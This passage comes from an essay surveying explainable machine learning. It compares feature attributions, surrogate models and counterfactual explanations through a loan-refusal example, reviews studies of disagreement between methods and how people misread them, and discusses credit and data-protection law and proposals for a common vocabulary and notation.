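| "You needed £45,000", told to a full-time carer | Income can change, and a pay rise would have the stated effect | The carer can't take on more work |
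| "You would have got an interview if you were white" | The applicant can use it to challenge the decision | Nobody can change their race to get an interview |
| A hiring model relies on age | A developer can remove age and test the new model | A rejected applicant can't become younger |

A counterfactual method that lets users freeze certain features, as DiCE does, addresses only whether the remaining features can change. The same is true of a metric that counts how many of these constraints a counterfactual satisfies. Neither is evidence that acting on the advice would work or that anyone would find it useful.

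### Can a bank know what its applicants can do?

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that features don't correspond neatly to actions. In their example, a model uses income and length of employment. An applicant is told only that she needs a higher income, so she may not know that length of employment matters. If she changes jobs to earn more, her length of employment resets, and the bank might refuse her despite the higher income. If she waits for a raise instead, both features improve, so she needs less extra income than she was told.

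Defenders of recourse can rightly reply that a causal model would, in principle, include such effects. But a new job changes several features at once, and Karimi and colleagues leave actions like this to later work.

Causal models don't determine how to compare the difficulty of different actions. Many methods scale each feature by how much it varies in the training data. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender might then equate a year of work with $5,000 of income, and another with $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for this applicant. Ustun and colleagues let the analyst choose the cost function, but the analyst still has to know what to put in it. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) addresses this problem of personalising recourse.

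Personalisation leads to what Barocas and colleagues call an autonomy paradox. To give an applicant advice that suits her life, the bank would need to know about her health, her family and her plans. Collecting all that would invade her privacy, and the bank would still be deciding what was best for her.

A better reply is to give her several options, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, or a tool for trying out her own. She can then use what she knows about her life without telling the bank. Barocas and colleagues answer that enough of these options would reveal the model, and that firms that want to keep it secret won't cooperate. This objection seems weaker against a short list than against an unlimited tool, because a short list reveals how the model behaves mostly in cases like hers.

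A short list lets the bank choose what goes on it. Suppose a higher income would qualify the applicant for an expensive loan, and paying off her debts would qualify her for a cheap one. The bank could tell her only about the income and profit if she took the expensive loan. Letting her name the interest rate she wants would reduce the bank's power, but she would have to know that other rates were available.

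The bank may also retrain its model while she is still saving. Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the bank must lend if she makes the recommended changes. This would protect her if the model changed, and the bank would bear the risk. But if the promise holds only when everything else stays the same, changing jobs could void it. To be useful, the promise would have to list the other features she must keep steady.

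She might also miss the recommended value. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years over people who have stayed for five or more, so someone who overshoots could end up worse off. A range of approved values would be safer advice than a single one.

### Should the applicant be the one to change?

Recourse leaves the work to the person who received the unfavorable decision. Huang and Grote contrast it with *contestability*, which they define as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Recourse assumes that the model is sound and aims for a better decision in the future. A person contests a past decision because they believe it was wrong, and the institution may prefer to hide the mistake.

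Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience and would also have been hired if he were white. A recourse method would report the missing year, because he can act on it. Even if that advice were correct and effective, he would spend a year making up for the employer's discrimination. They conclude that one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both recourse and contesting a decision, since the features that matter for contesting tend to be the ones people can't change.

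Showing people everything they might need is also difficult. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Someone has to test both changes together to find this out. With ten suspect yes/no features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

Defenders of recourse can accept most of this. Huang and Grote call recourse and contestability complementary, so their argument is against offering recourse alone. Recourse and contestability also overlap more than the Kenji example suggests. If Ustun and colleagues' solver proves that no feasible change would get an applicant approved, she has a reason to ask which of her fixed features is preventing approval. The proof doesn't establish discrimination, because the limits on her income or savings might be responsible, but it could justify a review.

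Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects more generally that recourse usually begins after someone has fixed the target, such as credit, admission or a job. Ji is concerned with large, often irreversible choices in which people are still working out what they want. One example is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made the degree look valuable, while AI is also automating the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. Even perfect advice on getting admitted wouldn't help the student decide whether to apply.

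Ji calls the recourse literature "a major advance", and its defenders can reply that helping people reach their goals was always a narrower task than helping them choose goals. Ji also cites Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument that people need a dependable way to reverse bad decisions. As Huang and Grote describe the argument, people need this because they can't plan their lives without it. That reason also applies to people who change their goals.

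Ji's objection has little force for someone who needs a loan this month. It matters more when the advice takes years to follow or reaches many people. If a screening model rejects applicants because they have one internship too few, and they all follow recourse advice to find another, the model begins to influence which careers they prepare for, even though the advice was accurate for each of them.

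## What goes wrong when one kind is read as another?

A correct explanation can mislead someone who mistakes it for another kind. The applicant whose income contributed +2 to her score might decide that she doesn't need to earn more, although a higher income would get her the loan. Similarly, when two methods rank the features of one prediction differently, data scientists may assume that one is wrong, although the two have measured different things.

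### What data scientists call disagreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, meaning that they picked different top features, put them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs.

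All but one of the 25 thought that the numbers couldn't be compared directly, because LIME produces the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP produces Shapley values, so they didn't mean that the numbers differed. Yet many still expected the rankings to match. This seems inconsistent, because the rankings come from the numbers, and numbers that measure different things can easily produce different rankings.

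Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' criteria into six measures for comparing two methods. Four are based on each method's top k features: the share that both methods include, the share that also have the same rank, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that also have the same rank and sign. The other two compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. One is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. The other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

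Two correct explanations can score badly on these measures, as the linear loan formula shows. Its slopes for history, savings and income were 3, 1 and 2, and the applicant's attributions were 0, −5 and +2. Ranked by absolute size, the slopes give the order history, income, savings, and the attributions give the reverse. The rank correlation is therefore −1, the lowest possible value.

For their experiments, Krishna and colleagues used LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. They explained models of four kinds of data:

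| Data | Features | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| 4,937 criminal defendants, whom the COMPAS scoring tool had rated high or low risk | 7 facts about each person | With a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 20 facts about each person | Generally more disagreement than for the defendants |
| News sentences, sorted by topic | Words | For most pairs, under 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists |
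| Photographs | Patches for LIME and KernelSHAP, pixels for the gradient methods | Rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad |

The methods scored higher on the share of top features in common, but high scores on that measure are easy to get with the defendant data. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, so any two lists must share at least three. Two random lists would share about 71% of their features on average.

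In the data on people, Vanilla Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs strongly disagreed. Han and colleagues' framework shows that the first pair estimates slopes and the second estimates contributions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make methods more likely to produce "differently false explanations". Complexity may be part of the reason, but the same pattern appeared with logistic regression, a simple model whose slopes and contributions are easy to calculate.

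They also asked 25 people, about half of them academics, to choose between conflicting explanations. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input only 7.0%. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition could defeat the purpose of explaining a model, because an explanation can be useful when it is unexpected, as LIME's list of words for the religious post was.

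The paper reports that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or described no way to resolve disagreements, but this figure comes from just 14 people, those who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using whichever method was easiest to implement, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

### When should two methods agree?

Sarpong and Commey think that much of this disagreement is unsurprising. Vanilla Gradients and KernelSHAP, for example, compute different quantities, so Sarpong and Commey write that "it would be strange if they agreed". They propose a four-step protocol for finding real disagreements:

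1. Check that both methods explain the same output (the same class's probability, for instance) and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and reference points.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget, such as more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all of the above.

Krishna and colleagues limited approximation error fairly well in their experiments. For the data on defendants, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 sets of features, which gives exact Shapley values, and for other methods they increased the number of samples until the results settled. However, many of their comparisons fail at the second step because a slope has no reference point. Their study can therefore show how often the outputs differ, but not how often a method has failed.

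*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) shows why approximation error matters. It tested whether grouping numerical values into bins changed KernelSHAP and LIME explanations. Both methods sample at random, so the study first measured how much their results varied between runs on unchanged inputs. The change in the attribution for age exceeded this noise in all six conditions for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME. Without the repeated runs, a researcher could have mistaken LIME's noise for an effect of the bins.

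The protocol doesn't check how methods handle interactions. For the first bank's applicant, occlusion attributed −0.18 to income and Shapley's rule attributed −0.14. Both used the same output, value function and reference point, and both calculations were exact. Under the protocol, this would count as a substantive disagreement, even though each method correctly computes a different quantity.

Differences between attribution methods can reveal interactions in the model, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they also claim that differences under different choices reflect "the choices, not the model". If a model only adds up separate effects of its features, occlusion and interventional Shapley values always match, so a difference between them shows that the model contains an interaction. Herbinger and colleagues prove a general version, in which the gap between two such methods is a weighted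 sum of interactions. Someone who attributed the gap only to the settings would miss these interactions.

### Finding regions where explanations agree

GRANITE, by Herbinger and colleagues, defines disagreement more narrowly, as a difference in how explanations fill in absent features or handle interactions. Under this definition, a local explanation can't disagree with a global one, nor an explanation of single features with one of feature groups, because they describe different things. Slopes also seem to fall outside the definition, since calculating a slope doesn't involve removing a feature. If so, nine of the 15 pairs of methods in Krishna and colleagues' study wouldn't count, because each includes a slope method, either Vanilla Gradients or SmoothGrad.

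GRANITE looks for regions of the data in which explanations agree. Suppose a model outputs 3x₁x₂, where x₁ has mean 0 and x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of x₁. A method that measures the effect of adding x₁ to an empty feature set gives x₁ a value of 0, because the two values of x₂ cancel out on average. Occlusion gives x₁ a value of 3x₁x₂. But in the region where x₂ = 1, the model outputs 3x₁, and both methods give x₁ that value.

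The program finds such regions by growing a small decision tree, choosing each split to reduce the disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues tried it on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten facts about the time and weather. In one analysis, the tree separated working days from other days, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on the rest. Averaging over all days hides this difference.

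Herbinger and colleagues measured the remaining disagreement on test data for three types of model and four pairs of explanations. One split left 21% to 42% of the original disagreement, and three levels of splits left 2% to 16%. These are large reductions, but they come from one data set, and the program chose its regions to minimise this disagreement. They also warn that effects that change smoothly may require many regions, which would make the result harder to understand.

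Restricting the comparison to one region also changes what the attributions measure. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants who have both a steady job and a guarantor. Across all applicants, occlusion and Shapley values can disagree. Among applicants with a guarantor, only the job affects the decision, so the two methods agree. But the guarantor now gets an attribution of zero, because everyone in the comparison has one. An applicant who didn't know about the restriction might conclude that her guarantor made no difference.

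### Different models, different reasons

Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP values for four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 data sets, using only test cases to which all five models gave the same label. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Across 20 of the data sets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% had no top feature in common.

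Such differences could affect an audit. On income data, the explanations consistently highlighted marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, a tree-based model, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. An auditor who saw only the logistic regression's explanations might be more likely to suspect sex discrimination than one who saw only XGBoost's.

The 76.8% figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because two models count as different if one ranks a feature third and the other ranks it fourth. Thackshanaramana calls the pairs "prediction-equivalent", which the paper defines as giving the same label to every case in a data set. But all five models agreed on only 68.3% of the test cases, and the study left out the rest. Even when two models both predict a default, one may assign it a probability of 51% and the other 99%. The models are different functions,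 so their attributions can differ and all be correct.

Thackshanaramana argues that the differences come from the type of model rather than chance in training. The main evidence is an experiment in which two XGBoost models with different random seeds got identical rankings, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of only 0.37. This evidence is weaker than it looks because XGBoost's default settings don't involve any random choices, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical. Another test suggests that chance in training does matter for some models, since pairs of neural networks had a rank correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, not far from the 40.1% for linear against tree-based models.

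Part of the gap could also come from the explanation methods. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. When it used LIME for both kinds of model on five data sets, the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which makes all models look more alike. A difference between the two versions of SHAP is also a plausible explanation, and the protocol's first two steps would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

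How much these differences matter depends on what one wants to explain. For an applicant whom the bank's model rejected, explanations of other models are mostly irrelevant. They matter more to someone who uses the model to learn about the world, since equally accurate models may suggest different patterns. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation among several models' attributions for one case. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. But a low score doesn't mean that the explanation of the bank's model is wrong.

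### What people infer from an explanation

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of how data scientists use explanation tools. It covered SHAP and a package for generalised additive models, glass-box models that add up a separate curve for each feature. After six pilot interviews, the researchers observed 11 data scientists using the tools to look for common problems, then surveyed 197 more. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. These results suggest that misreadings are likely, but newer work is more specific about what people get wrong.

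In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people often correctly read from a list of local attributions how the features ranked and whether each had raised or lowered the prediction, both of which the list displayed. They went wrong when they used the list to infer what would happen if a feature's value increased, which an attribution doesn't show.

People made the opposite mistake with counterfactuals. Seven participants thought that the features in the smallest change were the most important ones for the original prediction. In the linear loan example, however, the smallest change was to history, which had an attribution of zero. Four participants inferred a feature's general effect from the direction of the change, but that direction can differ from person to person. If a model favours people who have been in their job for two to four years, the counterfactual might be more time in the job for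 a newcomer and less for a veteran.

The study also showed participants curves of how the prediction for one person changes as a single feature varies. All the participants tried to rank the features from the shape or slope of these curves. *Explanation Navigator* calls such explanations "leaky", because people fill in the gaps with their own assumptions. This seems more accurate than calling the participants careless, since they wanted to know both which features mattered and what would happen if those features changed, and no single explanation gave them both.

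*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes similar inferences by business researchers, who read the sign of an attribution as the direction of an effect and its size as the effect's strength. In its example, LIME gives "Peer Influence" a positive coefficient for one user of an app store. Someone might take this to mean that more peer influence would make the model predict a higher chance of a download. This is a fair description of the surrogate near that user if LIME varied peer influence continuously, but not if it only switched it on and off. Neither version shows that peer influence causes people to download apps.

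Sarpong and Commey list three claims that they say have appeared in published papers, two of which concern the size of an attribution. One is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. This is false in the linear loan formula, where savings have an attribution of −5 but each extra £1,000 of savings adds 1 to the score. The other is that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. This doesn't follow from the features' attributions, because the model may have learned the phenomenon badly. Sarpong and Commey don't estimate how common these claims are.

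The remaining claim is that a feature caused the prediction. Sarpong and Commey reject this too, unless the researcher makes strong assumptions about where the data came from. That seems too strict given Janzing and colleagues' argument that the inputs do cause the program's output. The mistake is to extend the claim from an input value to the fact about the person that it records.

A reader who takes an attribution as advice makes several of these errors at once. She assumes that the attribution is a rate of change, that the rate holds all the way to the threshold, and that she could change one fact without affecting the others. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that even the first assumption may be no better than a guess.

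### Which kind would satisfy the law?

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give refused credit applicants a right to the specific reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on the regulation requires the principal reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to be helpful. The lender doesn't have to describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

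If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. Under the commentary, the lender can name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

Both methods are feature attributions that differ only in their reference point. Suppose applicants who just passed under the linear loan formula average (1, 5, 1). Compared with them, the applicant with (1, 0, 2) is 5 points short on savings and level on history, so savings are her main reason. If she is instead compared with all applicants, who average (3, 1, 2), she is 6 points short on history and only 1 on savings, so history is her main reason. A lender could therefore give either reason and comply with the rule.

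An interventional attribution fits this duty best. A conditional one could credit a factor the system never scored, as when tax gets half the credit for salary, and a surrogate could make the same mistake. A counterfactual isn't enough by itself, because it may leave out a principal reason. The closest one for this applicant changes only her history, so it would omit savings.

European law puts more weight on what the person can understand. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the right includes an explanation, in a form the person can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied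 to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The court added that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The ruling goes against Wachter and colleagues' view that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation, but it supports the counterfactual explanations they proposed. A single altered application may still not be enough, because the court referred to the *extent* to which a variation would change the result. A table showing the results for several incomes would fit that wording better. An attribution could also show which facts counted most. A surrogate is harder to defend, because its rule may not be the one the company applied.

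The GDPR also gives people the right to contest fully automated decisions about them, but counterfactuals are less suited to this than they seem. Huang and Grote consider them an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. If a clerk has doubled an applicant's debts in the file but the closest counterfactual changes only her income, the explanation won't draw her attention to the mistake. A copy of the data the model used would be more helpful. Huang and Grote also distinguish contesting a decision from justifying the use of a model for everyone, which requires evidence of overall reliability and fairness that an explanation of one refusal can't provide.

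Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. It is unclear whether the delay affects Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

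The article entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Attributions and counterfactuals could help explain the main elements. None of the three families can describe the system's role, because they only examine how f turns inputs into outputs. If a loan officer saw the score of 0.42 and could have approved the loan anyway, the bank would have to tell the applicant that separately.

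## Is there a shared vocabulary or notation?

Several researchers have proposed a common language, but the field hasn't settled on one. Some proposals define basic words, some provide a scheme for feature attributions, and one describes the whole procedure that leads from a model to an account that somebody reads. If papers used the same words and symbols for the same things, readers would mistake one kind of explanation for another less often.

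### Words

Palacio and colleagues use four main terms: the explanandum (what is to be explained), the explanation (a process), the explanans (its output) and the interpretation (someone assigning meaning to that output). For the refused loan applicant, the explanandum could be her score of 0.42, the explanation a run of KernelSHAP, and the explanans the list −0.14, −0.09 and +0.05. Reading −0.14 as income's share of the gap between her score and a typical applicant's is an interpretation.

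Palacio and colleagues require the explanandum to be an undisputed fact about the model, such as a parameter, a gradient or an output, so that the definitions are not circular. They also require a human reader. If only another program uses the result, they count the process as verification, not explanation.

"Interpretation" seems the most useful of the four terms. It depends on an agreement about how to read the output, such as which colours on a heat map stand for high values. Palacio and colleagues make the people who propose a method responsible for stating the context in which others can interpret its results. An applicant who reads an attribution of −5 for savings as the effect of saving another £1,000 has a correct explanans but a wrong interpretation. Her mistake is hard to describe if "explanation" covers the process, the output and the reading.

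Palacio and colleagues compare methods by asking what each one takes as input, what it returns, how it produces that output, and whether the result has a causal meaning. Their answers for LIME and SHAP are nearly identical. Both methods take an input and the model's prediction, query the model on altered inputs, and return the weights of a linear model, though SHAP's fit has a unique solution. Palacio and colleagues see no causal meaning in either result. They interpret LIME's weights as each feature's local influence, and SHAP's as each feature's average contribution to the prediction.

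This comparison shows what the methods share but leaves out important choices. Two lists of SHAP values for the same applicant would get the same answers even if one used typical customers as the reference and the other used approved customers. The verdict on causes is also debatable. Palacio and colleagues base it on the methods' unrealistic inputs and the inaccuracy of stand-in models, but Janzing and colleagues would reply that even an unrealistic input causes the program's output.

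Palacio and colleagues also claim that their framework guarantees fidelity, because an explanation is a well-defined function of true facts. This can't be fidelity in the usual sense, because a surrogate tree that disagrees with the bank's model on 60% of applicants with large savings is also a well-defined function of true facts.

The terms "explanation" and "explanans" fit counterfactual methods, although their source doesn't work through one. For a refused application, the explanation is the search for a change that would reverse the refusal, and the explanans is the altered application with an income of £45,000. Whether £45,000 is a reason for the refusal or advice for the next application is a matter of interpretation.

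Other researchers define the same words differently. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, offer a vocabulary of seven terms for people who use AI to analyse images of tissue. The table compares it with three others:

| Source | Interpretation or interpretability | Explanation or explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Palacio and colleagues | Assigning a meaning to an explanation | The process of describing facts so that a person understands them better |
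| Sarpong and Commey | How far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone | A broad category that includes counterfactuals, rules and examples |
| Zhong | How far an observer can make sense of an event, a model or an account | The capacity to construct and communicate an account that makes an outcome understandable |
| Innani and colleagues | Whether a pathologist can understand the model's reasoning from its structure or its ordinary outputs | Whether faithful and suitable evidence accompanies the output |

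These definitions conflict when applied to real cases. The second bank's linear formula is interpretable by Sarpong and Commey's definition before anyone explains it, whereas interpretation in Palacio and colleagues' sense requires an explanation first. Innani and colleagues give a calibrated probability shown beside a diagnosis as an example of explainability. By that standard, the loan applicant's score could be part of the explanation, but for Palacio and colleagues it is the explanandum.

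The pathology vocabulary has separate but similar-sounding terms for two ideas that are easy to confuse. A highlighted region has *causal validity* if altering it changes the model's prediction. An explanation has *causability* if it helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding of causes. A heat map that correctly shows a model relying on the edge of a slide would have causal validity but little causability.

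### Schemes for attributions

Researchers who work on attributions have been more precise. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 existing methods by three choices:

- *How the method removes features.* It can replace them with neutral values, average over a distribution of values, or use a separate model for each set of features.
- *What behaviour of the model it explains.* This can be one prediction, the error of one prediction, or performance on a whole data set.
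- *How it summarises each feature's influence.* It can remove features one at a time, apply Shapley's rule, fit an additive model, or pick out a set of influential features.

SHAP removes features by averaging over replacement values drawn from the data, explains a single prediction and uses Shapley's rule to measure each feature's influence. Permutation importance also draws replacement values from the data, but it explains performance on a data set and removes one feature at a time. The choices of how to remove features, what to explain and how to measure influence are largely independent, and Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

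*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter paper on the same framework, points out that every method of this kind relies on a function that assigns a number to each set of features. For explanations of single predictions, this is the value function v. Nearest-input counterfactuals don't fit this scheme. A counterfactual income of £45,000 is neither the applicant's own income nor an absent one, so no v(S) gives the bank model's output for it.

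Confusingly, Covert and colleagues describe removing features as "subtractive counterfactual reasoning", because it involves working out what would have happened without something. In that sense, every SHAP value is counterfactual. They also argue for the conditional average and for Shapley values, so their framework isn't neutral, but other researchers can use its three choices without accepting those arguments.

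*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes feature-based explanations along four dimensions. Features can be removed using a single baseline, the marginal (interventional) distribution or the conditional distribution. The quantity explained can be one prediction, the variance of the predictions or the model's performance. An effect can be *pure*, *partial* or *full*, depending on how much of the interactions it includes. Influence can be attributed to one feature, to a group of features jointly or to the interaction within a group.

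The applicant's figures show how the last two dimensions work. Functional ANOVA, a technique from statistics, splits her score into one part for each feature and each interaction:

0.42 = 0.60 − 0.10 (income) − 0.05 (debts) + 0.05 (address) − 0.08 (income with debts)

Income's pure effect is −0.10, its partial effect (its Shapley value) is −0.14, and its full effect (its occlusion value) is −0.18. Income and debts together, without the address, have a joint effect of −0.23, of which −0.08 is interaction. Without the labels "pure" and "full", a reader might think that either −0.10 or −0.18 is a mistake, though both are correct values for income.

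The word "interaction" is still ambiguous. In the earlier example with a copied feature, the model was f(x) = x₁, which has no interaction. But with the conditional average, each feature alone has a value of 1 and so do both together, so the scheme gives an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Fumagalli and colleagues would describe this as redundancy. It comes from the dependence between the features in the data, not from the model. The ambiguity disappears if the features are independent.

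Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods around five choices, each of which answers a question:

| Choice | Question |
|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? |
| Reference | Compared with what? |
| Path | Along what route from the reference to the input? |
| Perturbation distribution | Which neighbourhood counts as local? |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? |

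The path matters for methods such as Integrated Gradients, and the conservation rule matters for methods that work backwards through a network's layers. An analyst who can only query a model mostly has to settle the other three.

Sarpong and Commey also turn these choices into a checklist of ten items for papers that report attributions:

1. The model and the output under study
2. What counts as a feature, and any processing before display
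3. The reference
4. The value function or perturbation distribution
5. The path or sampling strategy
6. The axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't
7. The approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
8. The result of a sanity check
9. A measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. Known failure modes that could apply

The answers can be short, as in the example of a credit-risk model made of decision trees. The features are 14 columns of data, the reference is a sample of 1,000 records, and the value function is interventional. The calculation is exact, so there is no sampling error to report. The answer under the last item is a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

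Such a report would remove the ambiguity of the term "SHAP values" used alone. The sixth item would also distinguish Shapley values from occlusion, which generally doesn't satisfy efficiency. However, no item covers which question the attribution should answer. Researchers could complete all ten and then present the numbers as advice to applicants. The item on failure modes includes causal misreadings, so it might prompt a warning, but only if the researchers already recognise the danger.

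### Whole procedures

Zhong's framework, GFGE (General Framework for Generating Explanations), does record the question, along with the audience and the context. It divides the work of producing an explanation into five roles. In the table, they describe the three families when the analyst can only query the model:

| Role | Attribution | Surrogate | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data interpretation | What the features mean, and the reference population | What the features mean | Which features may change, and which combinations are plausible |
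| Model interpretation | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Output interpretation | The prediction | The model's outputs on altered inputs | The model's output for each candidate |
| Post-hoc analysis | Calculate the contributions | Fit the simple model | Search for candidates |
| Aggregation | Present the contributions | Report the rules or coefficients and where they apply | Report the altered input and its assumptions |

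Roles apply to the individual operations within a method, so a method can use one role several times. For example, a method that uses Shapley values to guide a counterfactual search has two steps of post-hoc analysis. Similar-looking explanations can also involve different roles. A rule from a surrogate tree comes from post-hoc analysis, while a rule that the bank's own model applies comes from model interpretation, and an applicant who saw only the printed rule couldn't tell which kind it was.

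Each claim in the explanation gets an *evidence record* with seven entries. For the applicant's counterfactual, the record might be:

- *Claim*: with an income of £45,000, the application scores 0.50
- *Source*: the bank's model
- *Operation*: a query
- *Earlier records*: the candidate that the search produced
- *Scope*: this applicant, with the same debts and address
- *Assumptions*: the rest of her file is correct
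- *Limitations*: nobody has checked whether she could earn £45,000

The last entry may not matter if she asked why the bank refused her, but the answer depends on it if she asked how to get the loan. In that case, Zhong would mark the missing evidence as unresolved.

The framework is less helpful with the mathematics. It would show the difference between a conditional and an interventional average only if the analyst remembered to write it down as an assumption. Zhong also acknowledges that fitting a method into the framework doesn't make its explanations faithful, understandable or useful.

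The framework's vocabulary doesn't match the others'. For Zhong, an analyst interprets evidence before explaining it, and the recipient then interprets the explanation. Palacio and colleagues use "interpretation" only for the second of these interpretations. Three of the framework's five roles also have "interpretation" in their names, although Zhong says that carrying out those roles isn't a person's act of interpretation.

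### The same letters for different things

The symbols are no more consistent than the words:

| | Covert and colleagues | Fumagalli and colleagues | Sarpong and Commey | Zhong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol for the model | f | F | f | M |
| Meaning of f | The model | With a subscript, one component of the model | The model | An explanation method |
| Meaning of D | The set of all features | The set of all features | With a subscript, the reference distribution | The input or inputs under study |

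Even closely related papers use "value function" differently. Fumagalli and colleagues use it for the model's output with some features missing, and call the quantity they then divide among the features the "explanation game". Herbinger and colleagues, who build on that work, use "value function" for the quantity they divide. These two quantities are equal for explanations of a single prediction but not for global importance, where the quantity divided is a variance or a measure of performance.

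These clashes are a nuisance, but a paper can fix them with a list of symbols. The gaps in what each proposal covers are more serious:

| Proposal | Attribution | Surrogate | Counterfactual | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palacio and colleagues | Input, output and meaning | Input, output and meaning | The terms fit, but there is no worked example | Reference point, value function and neighbourhood |
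| Covert and colleagues | Removal, behaviour and summary | Only models of presence and absence, such as LIME's | No place for new feature values | Target and distance |
| Fumagalli and colleagues | Four dimensions, including groups and interactions | No place for a function that runs on new cases | No place for new feature values | Target, distance and audience |
| Sarpong and Commey | Full notation and a checklist | Only sums over on/off switches | Outside the scope | The question that the reader wants answered |
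| Zhong | Steps and evidence | Steps and evidence | Steps, evidence, target and permitted changes | Exact mathematical definitions |

Only the two broadest proposals can include all three families of explanation, and they are also the least exact. Among the exact proposals, Han and colleagues' local function approximation leaves out counterfactuals, while Amgoud and Cooper's axioms cover only counterfactuals.

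### One form for all three

It is possible to write all three kinds of explanation in a common form that is more exact than Zhong's roles. The table below is a synthesis that combines parts of these proposals and doesn't appear in any of them. It describes three explanations of the first bank's refusal:

| | Attribution | Surrogate | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output explained | The score, f(x) = 0.42 | Decisions on applicants like her | The refusal, f(x) < 0.50 |
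| Input | x: £30,000 income, £12,000 debts, six years at one address | x, as the centre of the neighbourhood | x |
| Reference or target | Reference x′: a typical applicant, who scores 0.60 | None | Target: a score of at least 0.50 |
| Permitted changes | Replace any of her values with the typical applicant's | Vary her income, debts and address at random, staying near x | Change her income, debts or address to any realistic value |
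| Objective | Average each feature's marginal contributions over every order | Find a short rule that disagrees with f as rarely as possible | Find the smallest distance d(x, x*) |
| Type of output | A list of numbers: −0.14, −0.09, +0.05 | A function g: refuse if debts exceed a third of income | An input x*: the same application with an income of £45,000 |

The form helps explain why the surrogate and the counterfactual seem to contradict each other. By the surrogate's rule, she would get the loan with an income of £36,000, because her debts would then be exactly a third of it. The bank's model would still refuse her at that income, since otherwise a raise of £6,000 would have been a closer counterfactual than one of £15,000. The counterfactual has to be right about only one input, but the surrogate is fitted to agree with f on as many nearby applicants as possible, so it can be a good surrogate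 and still be wrong about her at £36,000.

All three columns even fit a single formula:

choose e from E to minimise cost(e; f, x, r, Z)

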